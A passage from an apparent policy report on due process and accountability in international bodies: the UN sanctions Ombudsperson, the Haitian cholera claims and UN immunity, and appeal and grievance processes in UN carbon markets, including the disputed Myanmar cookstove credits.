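According to the Security Council, Khalaf Al-Dulimi was the head of finance for Saddam Hussein's intelligence services. He was on a separate sanctions list for Iraq, and that list had no Ombudsperson. Switzerland had frozen his assets and those of his company, Montana Management, and planned to transfer them to a fund for rebuilding Iraq. The Swiss Federal Court checked that both names were on the list but held that it could not examine whether they belonged there.

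In 2013 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that the UN's arrangements for the Iraq list failed the equivalent protection test, and ruled against Switzerland by four votes to three. The Grand Chamber reached the same result in June 2016 by fifteen votes to two, but avoided the test. It presumed that the Council doesn't intend states to violate human rights unless it says so clearly. Because the resolution on Iraq did not expressly forbid national courts from examining a listing, the Grand Chamber held that the Swiss courts should have checked that the listing was not arbitrary. Critics found this reading strained, since the resolution required governments to freeze the funds and transfer them without delay.

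The Grand Chamber required much less than the Court of Justice had in Kadi. A national court need only check that a listing is not arbitrary, though it must have enough information to do so. The ruling also allowed governments to say that they were obeying both the Security Council and the Convention, which avoided a direct confrontation with the Council.

### What the Ombudsperson does

The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, in Resolution 1904. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, could collect information, talk to the petitioner and set out the main arguments for the committee, but she could not recommend an outcome, so the office did not yet amount to review. In June 2011, Resolution 1989 gave the Ombudsperson the power to recommend an outcome and also changed what happens after a recommendation.

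Any person or organization on the list can apply to be removed. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners*, the application needs no particular format and petitioners do not need a lawyer. Petitioners had a lawyer in 64 of the first 112 cases.

The Ombudsperson first spends four months gathering information from governments, and can extend this by two months. The Ombudsperson then spends two months in dialogue with the petitioner, which usually includes an interview in person and can also be extended by two months. After this dialogue, the Ombudsperson writes what the resolutions call a comprehensive report, with a recommendation, and presents it to the committee.

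If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, the listing continues. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing it, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. Without that agreement, a member who opposes removal can send the question to the Security Council, where a permanent member could use its veto. As of May 2024, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson, the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

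In 2002, one government could keep a person on the list by withholding its agreement. Now a government that wants to block a recommendation to remove someone must persuade all the other members or take the dispute to the full Council, where it would have to defend its position against an independent report.

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) lists the dates in Lionel Dumont's case, which show how long a review can take. The office sent his petition to the committee on December 28, 2023. It finished gathering information in June 2024 and delivered its report in October. The Ombudsperson presented the report on December 23, and the committee removed Dumont from the list 60 days later, on February 21, 2025. He received formal notice in March, almost fifteen months after the office sent his petition. Refusals come faster after the presentation. In three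 cases between July 2024 and March 2025, the committee refused the petition the same day.

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the person on the list today. This standard is much lower than proof of a crime, and the findings of national courts do not settle the matter, so a person may stay on the list despite an acquittal or be removed despite a conviction. The Ombudsperson judges the matter afresh and does not defer to the committee, which is a demanding standard of review. However, the *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) stresses that this is not a review of the original decision to list someone, even though it observes of a typical petitioner that "he has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing". A person can therefore be removed from the list without anyone having decided whether the committee was right to put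 them there.

### Results so far

By March 28, 2025, the UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 petitions. The committee had decided 105 of them after the full process, granting 72 and refusing 33. The successful petitions removed 67 people, 28 organizations and one duplicate entry from the list. Four more people came off the list while their cases were pending. Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025), a copy of a UN notice, records another successful petition that June.

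More than two-thirds of petitions had therefore succeeded, but the rate has fallen. In August 2018 the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) counted 57 petitions granted and 17 refused. Over the next six and a half years the committee granted 15 and refused 16. One likely explanation is that the weakest listings, many of them from the hurried months after September 11, 2001, were removed first. Some later petitioners had also been refused before. The figures do not show how many listings were mistakes, because a person who really did support Al-Qaida in 2001 may since have stopped.

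New petitions have become rare. The Ombudsperson's office received none between late March and late September 2024, and accepted one in the next six months. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, suspected that many listed people did not know the procedure existed.

### Secret evidence and insecure contracts

The Ombudsperson cannot order a government to disclose anything. By 2025 the office had 22 standing arrangements and one ad hoc arrangement for access to classified information. These set out in advance what the Ombudsperson may see and how much of it can appear in the report. Without an arrangement, the office depends on governments' goodwill. In the two cases it completed between March and September 2024, seven governments did not reply to it. In 2021, one government said it would prevent the Ombudsperson from meeting a petitioner in person (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021).

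Even when a government cooperates, the Ombudsperson may read material that the petitioner never sees. An independent person has then tested the evidence, which nobody outside the governments concerned did in 2001. But only the petitioner may know that a phone number belonged to a cousin or that a payment was for a used car. The Ombudsperson's access to the file does not help correct mistakes about such facts unless the Ombudsperson can put the substance of the allegation to the petitioner.

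Resolution 2734 of June 2024, which extended the office's mandate for three years, entitles petitioners to the comprehensive report, with security-sensitive passages removed, whether they win or lose. Earlier resolutions promised only a summary. Governments that supplied information also receive the report as soon as it goes to the committee. The public still cannot read these reports. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted versions when the committee had delisted the petitioner, but recognized that governments might then share less information.

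The office is fragile. After the second Ombudsperson, Catherine Marchi-Uhel, left in August 2017, the post stood empty for almost a year, and a legal officer sent the Council the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Update of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2018). The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract. In March 2025 the office reported that the contract depended on approval of the budget and that the UN could not guarantee funding for longer periods. The UN's shortage of cash had also forced the Ombudsperson, Malanjum, to cancel a trip to interview a petitioner and a character witness. The committee allowed two extra months, and he eventually made the trip. Slow translation was delaying other cases. In the same report, Malanjum announced that he would leave in October 2025.

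These conditions are odd for someone who has to tell the permanent members of the Security Council that they should release a terrorism suspect's money. A judge with such a contract would not look independent in most national systems. In 2012 Ben Emmerson, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, proposed giving the office power to make binding decisions as an adjudicator, but the Council did not take this up. Council members have a record of following the office's recommendations, which makes the lack of binding power matter less in practice, but they could stop following them.

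The Security Council can also remove people much faster for political reasons. In November 2025 it voted to take two men off the list, including Ahmed al-Sharaa, who had become president of Syria. The vote required neither a petition nor an Ombudsperson's report.

By August 2026 Council members had gone eight months without agreeing on who should chair their committees that year, mainly because of a dispute over the Iran committee (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). The 1267 committee still took some decisions, and in May it removed seven names from its list (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries*, 2026).

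### What the process is for

Whether all this amounts to due process depends on what due process is supposed to achieve. Devika Hovell, an international lawyer at the London School of Economics, addresses that question in her book *The Power of Process* (2016) and in related articles. She thinks the debate adopted standards from national courts too readily, without asking what they were meant to achieve in a political body such as the Council. In her account, fair procedure can make decisions more accurate, respect the dignity of the person affected, and serve a wider public interest in how an institution uses its power.

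The Ombudsperson process does best on accuracy. The Ombudsperson now collects the petitioner's account, compares it with what governments know and writes a conclusion. No such check yet exists before a listing, and an error may last for years if the listed person never applies for removal.

Respect for a person's dignity is a reason to hold a hearing even when it would not change the result. An in-person interview and a nearly complete report are ways of treating the petitioner as someone to whom the committee owes an explanation. The refusal to say whether the original listing was justified matters more if hearings are meant to respect dignity. Kadi was told after eleven years on the list that there was no longer a basis for keeping him there, which did not clear him.

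The public interest is the least well served. Other listed people cannot learn from earlier cases, and scholars cannot check whether the Ombudsperson treats similar petitioners alike. A court would normally publish its reasons, but Malanjum's redacted reports would go some way toward the same openness without giving anyone new powers over the Council. Hovell's approach has the advantage of identifying improvements like this, which do not depend on the Council accepting a judge.

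### Did the courts force the change?

The timing suggests that European court rulings pushed the Security Council to introduce a form of review. Resolution 1904 came fifteen months after the Court of Justice annulled Kadi's freeze, and its preamble acknowledged legal challenges to the sanctions. In 2010 the General Court criticized the new Ombudsperson arrangement because removal from the list still needed consensus. Nine months later the Security Council changed that rule. The courts also had leverage, because if they kept annulling freezes, listed people could move money through some of the world's largest financial centers, and European governments would have to choose between their own courts and the Security Council.

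The Security Council began to change the procedure before any court ruled against it. The 2002 procedure followed Swedish protests. Governments at the 2005 UN summit called for "fair and clear procedures" for listing and delisting, and the Council created the focal point in 2006, after the Court of First Instance had upheld the freezes. Sweden, Switzerland and other governments pressed for a better procedure throughout. The litigation was already under way, so it may have influenced even these early reforms.

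The courts did not get the judicial protection they asked for, either. The Council instead offered an official who makes recommendations. *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* (Lang, 2021) examined the negotiations over both resolutions and concluded that a court was never a realistic option. The permanent members could accept a procedure that resembled adjudication as long as they formally kept the final word.

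The Council's other lists give a rough idea of what it would have done without this pressure. In June 2011, it split the Taliban from the Al-Qaida list and strengthened the Ombudsperson on the same day, but left people on the Taliban list with only the focal point. People on the lists for particular conflicts and for nuclear proliferation also had only the focal point. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of UN Security Council sanctions*, point out that these other lists contain most of the people and organizations under UN sanctions, and argue that the Council continued to deny them due process after 2009.

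Differences between the lists complicate the comparison. The terrorism list had no geographical limit and reached people with bank accounts and lawyers in Europe, while many people on the other lists were involved in wars far from any court that might help them. The Iraq list is an exception, because Al-Dulimi won his case at the European Court of Human Rights. The Council still did not extend the Ombudsperson's mandate to that list. The Grand Chamber had read the resolution so that Switzerland could comply with both its UN duties and its duties under the European Convention, which left the Council with little reason to respond.

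On this evidence, the Council would probably have adopted some procedure even without the European court rulings, but one much more like the focal point, which forwards requests. The rulings seem to be why people on the terrorism list instead have an Ombudsperson, whose recommendations usually decide the matter. Diplomatic pressure has since achieved a little more for people on the other lists. In July 2024, without a comparable court defeat, the Council adopted Resolution 2744, which gave the focal point a larger role in collecting information and dealing with petitioners but did not give those petitioners an Ombudsperson.

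## Cholera in Haiti: claims against an organization immune from suit

Yassin Kadi could contest his UN listing by suing the European institutions that froze his money. The Haitians who caught cholera in 2010 had no such intermediary to sue, because the sewage that started the epidemic came from a UN peacekeeping base. A treaty protects the UN from suit in national courts but requires it to provide another way to settle private claims. The UN rejected the Haitians' claims without a hearing, and American courts held that it was still immune.

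### The outbreak and the evidence

The UN mission in Haiti (MINUSTAH) had a camp at Mirebalais, beside a stream that flows into the Artibonite River. Nepalese peacekeepers began arriving there on October 8, 2010, after training in Kathmandu during a cholera outbreak. According to Alston's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2016), a sanitation contractor emptied the camp's waste tanks about a week later. The septic pit was full, so the driver dumped the load, and much of it ran into the stream. By the next morning, many people downstream were infected.

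Haiti had no recorded cholera before that month. By late May 2016 the UN had counted 9,145 deaths and 779,212 infections, and some studies put the true death toll much higher. Two years later the count had reached about 9,750 deaths, according to Stabroek News' *U.N. criticised for failing on promise to help Haiti cholera victims* (2018).

In May 2011, a panel of independent experts appointed by Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon traced the outbreak to human contamination of the stream with a South Asian strain of cholera. It rejected the theory, suggested by some scientists, that cholera bacteria already living in Haitian waters had multiplied after the earthquake of January 2010. But the panel added that the disease could not have spread as it did without Haiti's poor sanitation and health care, and concluded that the outbreak was not the fault of any group or individual.

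UN officials relied on that conclusion for years. Philip Alston, a law professor at New York University who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, objected that the experts had applied no legal standard of fault. In 2013 the experts wrote that people at the base were the most likely source, and explained that they did not feel anyone had introduced cholera deliberately. That left open whether the UN had been negligent, as the victims alleged.

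Almost four years after the spill, UN auditors still found the mission's waste management system unsatisfactory. The United Nations (2014) told human rights experts that the mission had acted to build more septic tanks and soak pits at Mirebalais and other bases.

### "Not receivable"

In November 2011 lawyers submitted a petition to MINUSTAH on behalf of about 5,000 victims. They asked for a fair hearing, compensation, preventive measures and a public apology. Sixteen months later Patricia O'Brien, the UN's chief lawyer, replied that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would involve "a review of political and policy matters". The lawyers then asked for a mediator or a meeting, and O'Brien refused both.

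Her answer depended on the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. Section 2 gives the UN immunity "from every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity. Section 29 requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes "of a private law character", such as those over a contract or an injury. O'Brien put the claims outside Section 29 by classifying them as political.

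The UN had also promised to settle such disputes through a standing claims commission, which its agreements with countries that host peacekeepers routinely provide for. The UN and the host government each appoint one member, and they choose the chair together. If they cannot agree, the model agreement lets either side ask the president of the International Court of Justice to choose. A Council of Europe paper explains that the commission's awards are binding.

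No peacekeeping mission has ever set up a claims commission. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1997) suggested that host governments might have lacked interest, or that claimants might have been satisfied with the UN's own claims review boards. The Secretary-General wanted to keep the commission as an option because people might see those boards as judging the UN's own case. *Remedies for Harm Caused by UN Peacekeepers* reports that the boards have worked well for everyday claims. For example, the UN has often processed claims over traffic accidents, even though these too involve alleged negligence.

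Alston thought the cholera claims were of the same kind. The victims accused the UN of failing to screen its troops, dispose of sewage safely and test the water. A company whose sewage polluted a river would owe its neighbors similar care. If a claim were political because it required a review of waste management, he argued, nobody could ever claim damages from the UN.

The UN cited its rejection of claims over the Rwandan genocide, the Srebrenica massacre and lead contamination at camps it had set up in Kosovo. The first two concerned peacekeepers' failure to protect people from attack, which was a matter of how they carried out their mandate. The Kosovo case is closer to Haiti's, though Alston pointed out that the lead was there before the UN arrived. O'Brien's argument has some force for the failure to screen troops, because the choice of medical tests to require of peacekeepers worldwide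 is partly a policy matter, but it is much less convincing for the sewage.

The UN never published the legal opinion behind O'Brien's letters, so outsiders could not examine its reasoning. UN lawyers also told officials not to discuss responsibility in public, according to *Extracting Accountability*, an account of the effort to change the UN's position.

### Why the courts upheld immunity

In October 2013 victims sued the UN, its mission and two senior officials in federal court in New York. The UN did not appear, but the US government argued on its behalf. The trial judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and the federal Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016).

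The victims argued that the UN enjoyed immunity under Section 2 only if it met its obligation under Section 29. The appeals judges read the Convention much as they would a contract. Section 2 names one exception to immunity, an express waiver, and they took this to exclude any others. They added that people who want to make one obligation depend on another usually write "if" or "provided that", and found no such words connecting the two sections. They also gave great weight to the US government's interpretation, which agreed with theirs.

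The victims pointed out that in 1998 the UN had told the International Court of Justice that its immunity did not leave claimants without a remedy. The judges hearing the victims' case replied that this showed, at most, that the UN considered Section 29 binding. French and Italian courts had linked immunity to the availability of another forum, but those cases concerned other agreements.

The victims also argued that the UN had broken the Convention and so lost its protection. The Second Circuit held that private people have no standing to raise a treaty violation unless a state objects. The Haitian government could have objected but had not, and neither had any other state, so the court did not decide whether the UN had broken the Convention.

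The UN therefore decided for itself whether it owed the victims a hearing, and they could not ask a court to review that decision. In the terrorism cases, European courts could annul the freezes that carried out the Security Council's orders, which helped bring about the Ombudsperson. The New York ruling put no similar pressure on the UN. But it suggests that the founders of new organizations, including any AI agency, could remedy this by expressly making immunity conditional on a working claims process.

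### The apology and the money

A draft of Alston's report leaked in August 2016, the same month as the appeals ruling. He called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". *Case of the Day* (2016), a post on the legal blog Letters Blogatory, replied that the ruling proved him wrong about "legally indefensible", but urged the UN to offer the victims some remedy now that its immunity was safe. The reply is only partly right, because the court rejected just one argument Alston had found persuasive, that immunity depends on complying with Section 29. He also wanted the UN to keep its immunity, and the court did not rule on his main complaint, that the UN had refused to provide any alternative to litigation.

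The UN now promised "material assistance and support" for victims but still denied legal responsibility. CGLJ's *UN Pledges Assistance to Haiti Cholera Victims, Avoids Legal Responsibility* (2016) reports that the Deputy Secretary-General defended this position by saying that one could "combine a firm legal position with compassion". In December, Ban apologized to the Haitian people, saying the UN was "profoundly sorry for our role", as quoted by Atlanta Black Star. He asked for $400 million over two years, partly to fight cholera and improve water and sanitation, and partly to help the people and communities the disease had affected most.

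Contributions were voluntary. Senior UN diplomats told The Lancet (2017) that the United States and other powerful countries had opposed making them compulsory. By April 2018 the fund had received $8.7 million, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office (2018), which administers it. Some of this was unspent money that 31 governments had agreed to transfer from the Haiti mission's budget.

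Contributions totaled $21.9 million by the end of 2025, about 5.5 percent of the target, according to the latest accounts in the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). No one contributed during 2025. The US aid agency had provided $10 million of the total, and South Korea and Japan about $2 million each. Nepal had given $5,237, and Belize, Grenada and Palau $79 each. The fund had transferred almost all the money to UN agencies, leaving a balance of 56 cents.

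Those contributions come to about $27 for each person infected in the first epidemic, but the fund did not pay victims individually. HaitiLibre's *The UN inaction deprives Haitian victims of cholera of justice* reports that UN human rights experts criticized the organization for ruling out such payments, apparently without consulting victims or studying in detail whether they were feasible. The agencies had spent $17.8 million by the end of 2024, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *UN Haiti Cholera Response Multi-Partner Trust Fund 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Some of it paid for emergency health work, and the rest supported projects in 43 communities, including a solar-powered grain mill and a reopened youth center.

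Cholera returned in October 2022, after about three and a half years without a confirmed case. By the end of 2024 Haiti had reported 1,351 deaths in the new outbreak, and UNICEF (2025) counted 71 more in 2025.

The UN experts linked the shortage of money to the denial of legal responsibility. They said asking governments for charity was "entirely different from payments linked to a legal obligation", according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic complaint prompts UN experts to urge justice for Haiti cholera epidemic*. Alston had predicted the problem, asking why governments that had already agreed to cover only 18 percent of Haiti's $2.2 billion plan to eliminate cholera would be more generous unless the UN accepted responsibility. Governments might also have resisted paying a legal debt, but they would have found it harder to treat their share as optional.

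### The case for immunity

The UN often works in countries whose governments or courts may be hostile to it. If local judges could order it to pay damages, a government could use lawsuits to punish a mission or drive it out. Alston accepts this argument, and it is a good reason to keep claims out of national courts. But it does not justify refusing a claims commission, because the UN would appoint one of the commission's members and help choose its chair.

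Defenders of immunity also worry about the cost of claims. The United Nations argued in 1997 that paying claims leaves less money for other missions, and that a host country should bear part of the risk because it benefits from the peacekeepers. The victims who sued in New York sought $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. Alston calculated that paying these amounts to everyone affected would cost almost $40 billion, nearly five times the UN's annual peacekeeping budget.

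The UN could not have paid that, but its rules allowed much lower awards. In 1998 the General Assembly limited compensation for injury, illness or death to $50,000 per claim and tied the amount to local standards. At the maximum, the 9,145 deaths counted by May 2016 would have cost about $457 million, not much more than Ban later requested. Claims for illness would have added far more, so Alston suggested that community programs might form part of the settlement for survivors. But the cap does not apply to gross negligence, which left the UN's potential liability uncertain.

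A lump-sum settlement could have dealt with this uncertainty. In 1965 the UN accepted financial liability to Belgium for damage that UN agents had caused unlawfully, in an agreement that expressly preserved the UN's immunity. It made similar agreements with Luxembourg and Italy.

Countries might also hesitate to supply troops if their soldiers' mistakes could lead to large claims. Alston replied that the UN should bear most of the cost and could insure against it. That would reassure most countries, but in 1997 the UN reserved the right to recover money from a troop-contributing country in cases of gross negligence. Nepal might have worried about this even if the UN had paid the victims first.

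Others feared that one settlement would encourage many more claims. Alston answered that this could happen only if the UN was already refusing many people unfairly. He underestimates the problem, because even weak claims take time and money to investigate. The UN could reduce that burden with filing deadlines and a quick way to reject baseless claims, without turning away everyone harmed by the same accident.

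### What narrower immunity achieved

A dispute over a power plant in India tested what happens when an international organization has less protection from lawsuits. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), a member of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, helped finance the coal-fired Tata Mundra plant in Gujarat on the condition that the plant's owner meet environmental standards. Local residents, including fishers and farmers, said the plant had damaged their health and livelihoods. They sued the IFC in Washington, where it is based, for failing to enforce the standards.

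Lower courts dismissed the case because they considered international organizations almost completely immune. In 2019 the US Supreme Court disagreed, holding in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that an American statute gives such organizations only the immunity that foreign governments have. People can sue a foreign government over some commercial activities connected with the United States, so the residents could now argue that the IFC's lending was such an activity.

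The residents lost again in 2020, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021). A lawsuit falls under the exception only if its core concerns conduct in the United States. The residents argued that the IFC had made its lending and supervision decisions in Washington, but the judges answered that those decisions would not have been wrongful without the plant's operation and the injuries in India. They compared the case to that of a woman who bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by a train in Austria. The Supreme Court had held that the core of her claim was the accident. The judges also held that the IFC had not waived its immunity. In April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*).

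The 2019 ruling removed a barrier for people with commercial claims centered on the United States, but it did little for people harmed abroad by development loans. After the 2020 dismissal, EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* predicted that not even a trickle of lawsuits would follow. The 2019 ruling would not have helped the Haitians either, because it interpreted an American statute, while the New York courts had relied on the 1946 Convention, which has no exception for commercial activity. Even if the statute's exception had applied to the UN, the Haitians' claims would probably have fallen outside it, because running a peacekeeping camp is not ordinarily a commercial activity and the sewage entered a river in Haiti, not the United States.

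## UN carbon markets: an appeal process long debated, then adopted

Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a carbon market created by the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a UN committee called the Executive Board decided whether individual projects, such as a wind farm in India or a dam in Panama, could earn carbon credits, and how many. International bodies usually set rules and leave national agencies to apply them to particular companies. The Board's refusal could cost a developer a great deal of money, and its approval could help finance a project that local people opposed, but neither the developer nor the local people could appeal. In 2009 governments asked for an appeal process, then spent years negotiating one without adopting it. The CDM's successor, the carbon market under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, has had an appeal process since 2024.

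### How the Executive Board approved projects

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets for rich countries but not for developing ones. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let governments and companies in rich countries meet part of their obligations by paying for reductions in developing countries. Each credit they received represented a reduction of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas.

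A developer first wrote a design document that described the project, estimated what emissions would have been without it, and argued that it would not go ahead without income from credits. The host government had to approve the project. The developer then hired an outside auditor, accredited by the Board, to check the document. The auditor posted the document online for 30 days of public comment and had to explain how it had taken the comments into account. Because the developer chose and paid the auditor, the auditor had a commercial reason to be lenient.

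If the auditor was satisfied, it asked the Board to register the project. Registration followed automatically after a fixed period, originally eight weeks, unless a government involved in the project or at least three of the Board's ten members asked for a review. After a review, the Board could register the project, require corrections or reject it. Once the project was running, the developer measured the reductions, an auditor verified them and the Board issued the credits.

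The Board registered more than 7,800 projects in this way and issued more than two billion credits. Few international bodies have made so many decisions about individual companies. The Board performed three of the four duties fairly well. It published design documents and audit reports, let outsiders take part through the comment period, and issued written rulings on disputed requests. But its "review" was only a closer look at a request by the Board itself, and nobody outside the Board could examine its decisions.

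### What people near the Barro Blanco dam could do

The Board registered the Barro Blanco dam in western Panama in 2011. Its reservoir would flood land belonging to the Ngäbe, an indigenous people, and many of them said nobody had obtained their consent. Under the CDM's rules, they could comment during the 30 days when the design document was online, if they had heard about it and could read a technical document in English. After that, they could only write letters to the Board. They had no right to appeal the registration and no procedure for getting it canceled.

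They had more success with the dam's lenders. The Dutch and German development banks that had helped finance it had an independent complaints panel. In 2015 the panel found that, before approving the loans, the banks should have looked more carefully at whether the indigenous authorities had consented. The finding did not stop the dam. Panama's government withdrew its approval of the project under the CDM in late 2016, but by then the reservoir was already flooding Ngäbe land.

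### Why the talks on appeals failed

In 2009, the governments asked the Board to design appeals against "the rejection or alteration of requests for registration or issuance", as the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) recorded in its *Information note regarding the appeals process for appeals against adverse rulings*. This would have let developers appeal when the Board turned down their projects, but it would not have helped people who objected to an approval, such as the Ngäbe.

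Carbon Market Watch (2010), a group that monitors carbon trading, immediately complained that the first draft left out affected communities. The following March, CDM Watch, ClientEarth and Transparency International asked governments for an independent appeals body and broad standing, including for people acting in the public interest (*Procedures, mechanisms and institutional arrangements under the CMP to allow for appeals*, 2011).

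Governments took over the drafting and disagreed on basic points. Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets. In one draft (UNFCCC, 2011), the brackets enclosed a role for the enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee, an existing body that could have heard the appeals. By a later draft (UNFCCC, 2012), governments had moved to a new appeals body, but the word "approval" was still in brackets because they had not settled whether anyone could challenge a decision in a developer's favor.

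That was the hardest question because appeals against refusals help developers and the countries that want their investment, while appeals against approvals help neighbors and critics. Appeals against approvals also make every credit less certain for its buyer. Governments that wanted only appeals against refusals had little reason to accept both kinds, and the climate talks proceed by consensus. Credit prices also collapsed around 2012, which probably made the matter seem less urgent. Appeals were still on the agenda in May 2016, when Carbon Market Watch (2016) again urged governments to adopt a procedure. According to a later UNFCCC paper, the CDM procedure "ultimately was not adopted".

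### The procedure under Article 6.4

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement created a successor market with a similar structure. Its twelve-member Supervisory Body registers projects and issues credits. The market's basic rules, which governments agreed on in 2021, allow "stakeholders", project participants and participating governments to appeal the Supervisory Body's decisions or bring a grievance to an independent process. Governments left the details to the Supervisory Body, which adopted them in May 2024 in the UNFCCC's *Appeal and grievance processes under the Article 6.4 mechanism*.

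| | Appeal | Grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | People entitled to take part in the project's local consultation, project participants, and national authorities of the governments involved | Local people, communities and organizations that suffer or may suffer direct harm |
| Subject | Approval or rejection of a project's registration, later changes, credits or renewal | Social, economic or environmental harm from a registered project |
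| Deadline | 28 days after publication of the decision, or 14 days if it concerns credits | Any time during the project's crediting period |
| Fee | $30,000, with some waivers | None |
| Who decides | Three outside experts | Three outside experts |
| Possible result | The panel upholds the decision or sends it back | The panel recommends action, such as suspending new credits |

Approvals can be appealed, which settles the question that had stalled the CDM talks. An appellant can argue that the Supervisory Body exceeded its powers, misapplied its rules, got an important fact wrong or relied on false information from the developer or auditor. The panel is supposed to defer to the Supervisory Body on facts and on the application of its own standards, except where the appellant claims an error. Appellants normally have to claim an error to appeal at all, so the standard of review is fairly demanding.

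The secretariat chooses each panel from a list of 30 experts. These experts cannot be members of the Supervisory Body or work for it, an auditor or a national authority. Processing stops as soon as an appeal arrives. The panel must give reasons for its ruling, which the secretariat publishes. If the panel sends a decision back, the Supervisory Body has 30 days to decide again and explain how it has dealt with the panel's conclusions. It may reach the same result. Neither appeal panels nor grievance panels can award compensation, and the Supervisory Body can decline to follow a grievance panel's recommendations.

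A panel normally has only 14 days from publication of an appeal to rule on it. The chair of the Supervisory Body has the same 14 days to submit the reasoning behind the decision under appeal, so the panel might receive it on the day its ruling is due.

Martin Hession, then vice chair of the Supervisory Body, welcomed the procedure as "one that holds us accountable for our decisions" (quoted by Sharing4Good). Civil society groups were less satisfied. In a submission shortly before the adoption, Carbon Market Watch (2024) told the Supervisory Body that the draft was not ready. It had earlier urged the body to consult indigenous peoples and others who would use the grievance process, in addition to the one week allowed for written comments.

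The fee drew particular criticism. Appellants get a full refund if the panel sends the decision back and most of the fee back if it finds the appeal ineligible, but they lose the fee if it upholds the decision. In comments on an earlier draft, Carbon Market Watch (2024) argued that a refund does not remove the barrier, because people must first find the money and then risk losing it. *Supervisory Body's criteria or rationale for fees to be levied on communities*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, objected that the Supervisory Body had not explained the basis for charging communities. The final text allows a waiver for vulnerable groups, but the Supervisory Body, whose decision is under appeal, must approve it. The waiver does not apply to appeals about credits.

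### The first credits

UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Supervisory Body* (2025) records no appeals or grievances between October 10, 2024, and October 30, 2025, the first full year of both processes. There was little to contest, since the Supervisory Body had approved only 14 projects, all transferred from the CDM, and had received no requests for credits.

In February 2026 the Supervisory Body approved the first credits, for a project that distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar. A South Korean foundation coordinates the project, and South Korean companies were to receive most of the credits. The Supervisory Body's chair, Mkhuthazi Steleki, said that more conservative calculations had produced about 40 percent fewer credits than older systems would have, according to UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026). The approval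 was subject to a 14-day appeal period.

Myanmar's army had seized power in 2021, and the country was in a civil war. On June 11, about three months after the appeal period ended, a group of organizations published a report linking the project to institutions under military control, as described in Global Forest Coalition's *First UN Paris Agreement “High-Integrity” Carbon Credits Linked to Myanmar Junta* (2026). In October more than 130 groups called on the Supervisory Body to suspend the credits and order an independent assessment, in Global Forest Coalition's *Open Letter to the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2026). Military authorities had carried out and monitored the project for all but one of the 17 months that the credits covered. Because of the fighting, the auditors had not visited the project, which had distributed nearly a million stoves. They had relied on 22 online interviews,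 only two of them with women.

The foundation replied that the project began in 2018 under a civilian government, that working with ministries did not mean endorsing the country's leaders, and that the UN had approved remote audits. It also said it was confident in its local staff's monitoring. The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) reports these answers and the withdrawal of several South Korean buyers, including the state power company KEPCO, which cited political risk. In September Verra, the largest certifier of voluntary carbon credits, paused its own projects in Myanmar.

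An appeal panel could have examined some of the critics' points, such as whether 22 interviews were enough evidence, which is a question about facts and the application of audit standards. But the organizations that wrote the report had no standing merely as campaigners. They would have needed to act for someone entitled to join the local consultation, such as a villager who used one of the stoves. That person would have had two weeks to learn of the decision, prepare a sworn statement with detailed arguments and pay $30,000, many times what a typical household in Myanmar earns in a year. The appeal would also have had to be in one of the UN's six official languages, which do not include Burmese. Appellants can keep their names confidential, which would matter to someone challenging a project that a military government helped run.

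A grievance is free to file and has a much longer deadline, but it requires direct harm to local people. Someone mistreated by officials carrying out the project might qualify. The broader objections, that the credits overstate the reductions and that the project benefits a military government, would be hard to present as an injury to a particular villager.

The UNFCCC's web page *Appeals and Grievances* lists no cases. The secretariat has to publish any appeal that a panel accepts as eligible, so no panel seems to have accepted one, although someone may have filed an appeal that failed at an earlier stage. The page is weaker evidence about grievances, because a panel can have those that accuse specific people or organizations withheld from publication. The groups instead used an open letter, much as the Ngäbe's supporters had to under the CDM. In November the International Court of Justice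 ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority. Munnion (2026), in *Landmark Myanmar genocide ruling piles pressure onto UN carbon market body*, complained that the Supervisory Body was still refusing to suspend the credits. A UN spokesperson told reporters in early December that the body would consider the concerns at a meeting in February 2027.

According to the UNFCCC's *Draft annual report of the Supervisory Body* (2026), the Supervisory Body has no process for removing a project from the register, even if it agrees with the critics, and plans to ask governments in 2027 for permission to create one.

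### What governments settled in advance

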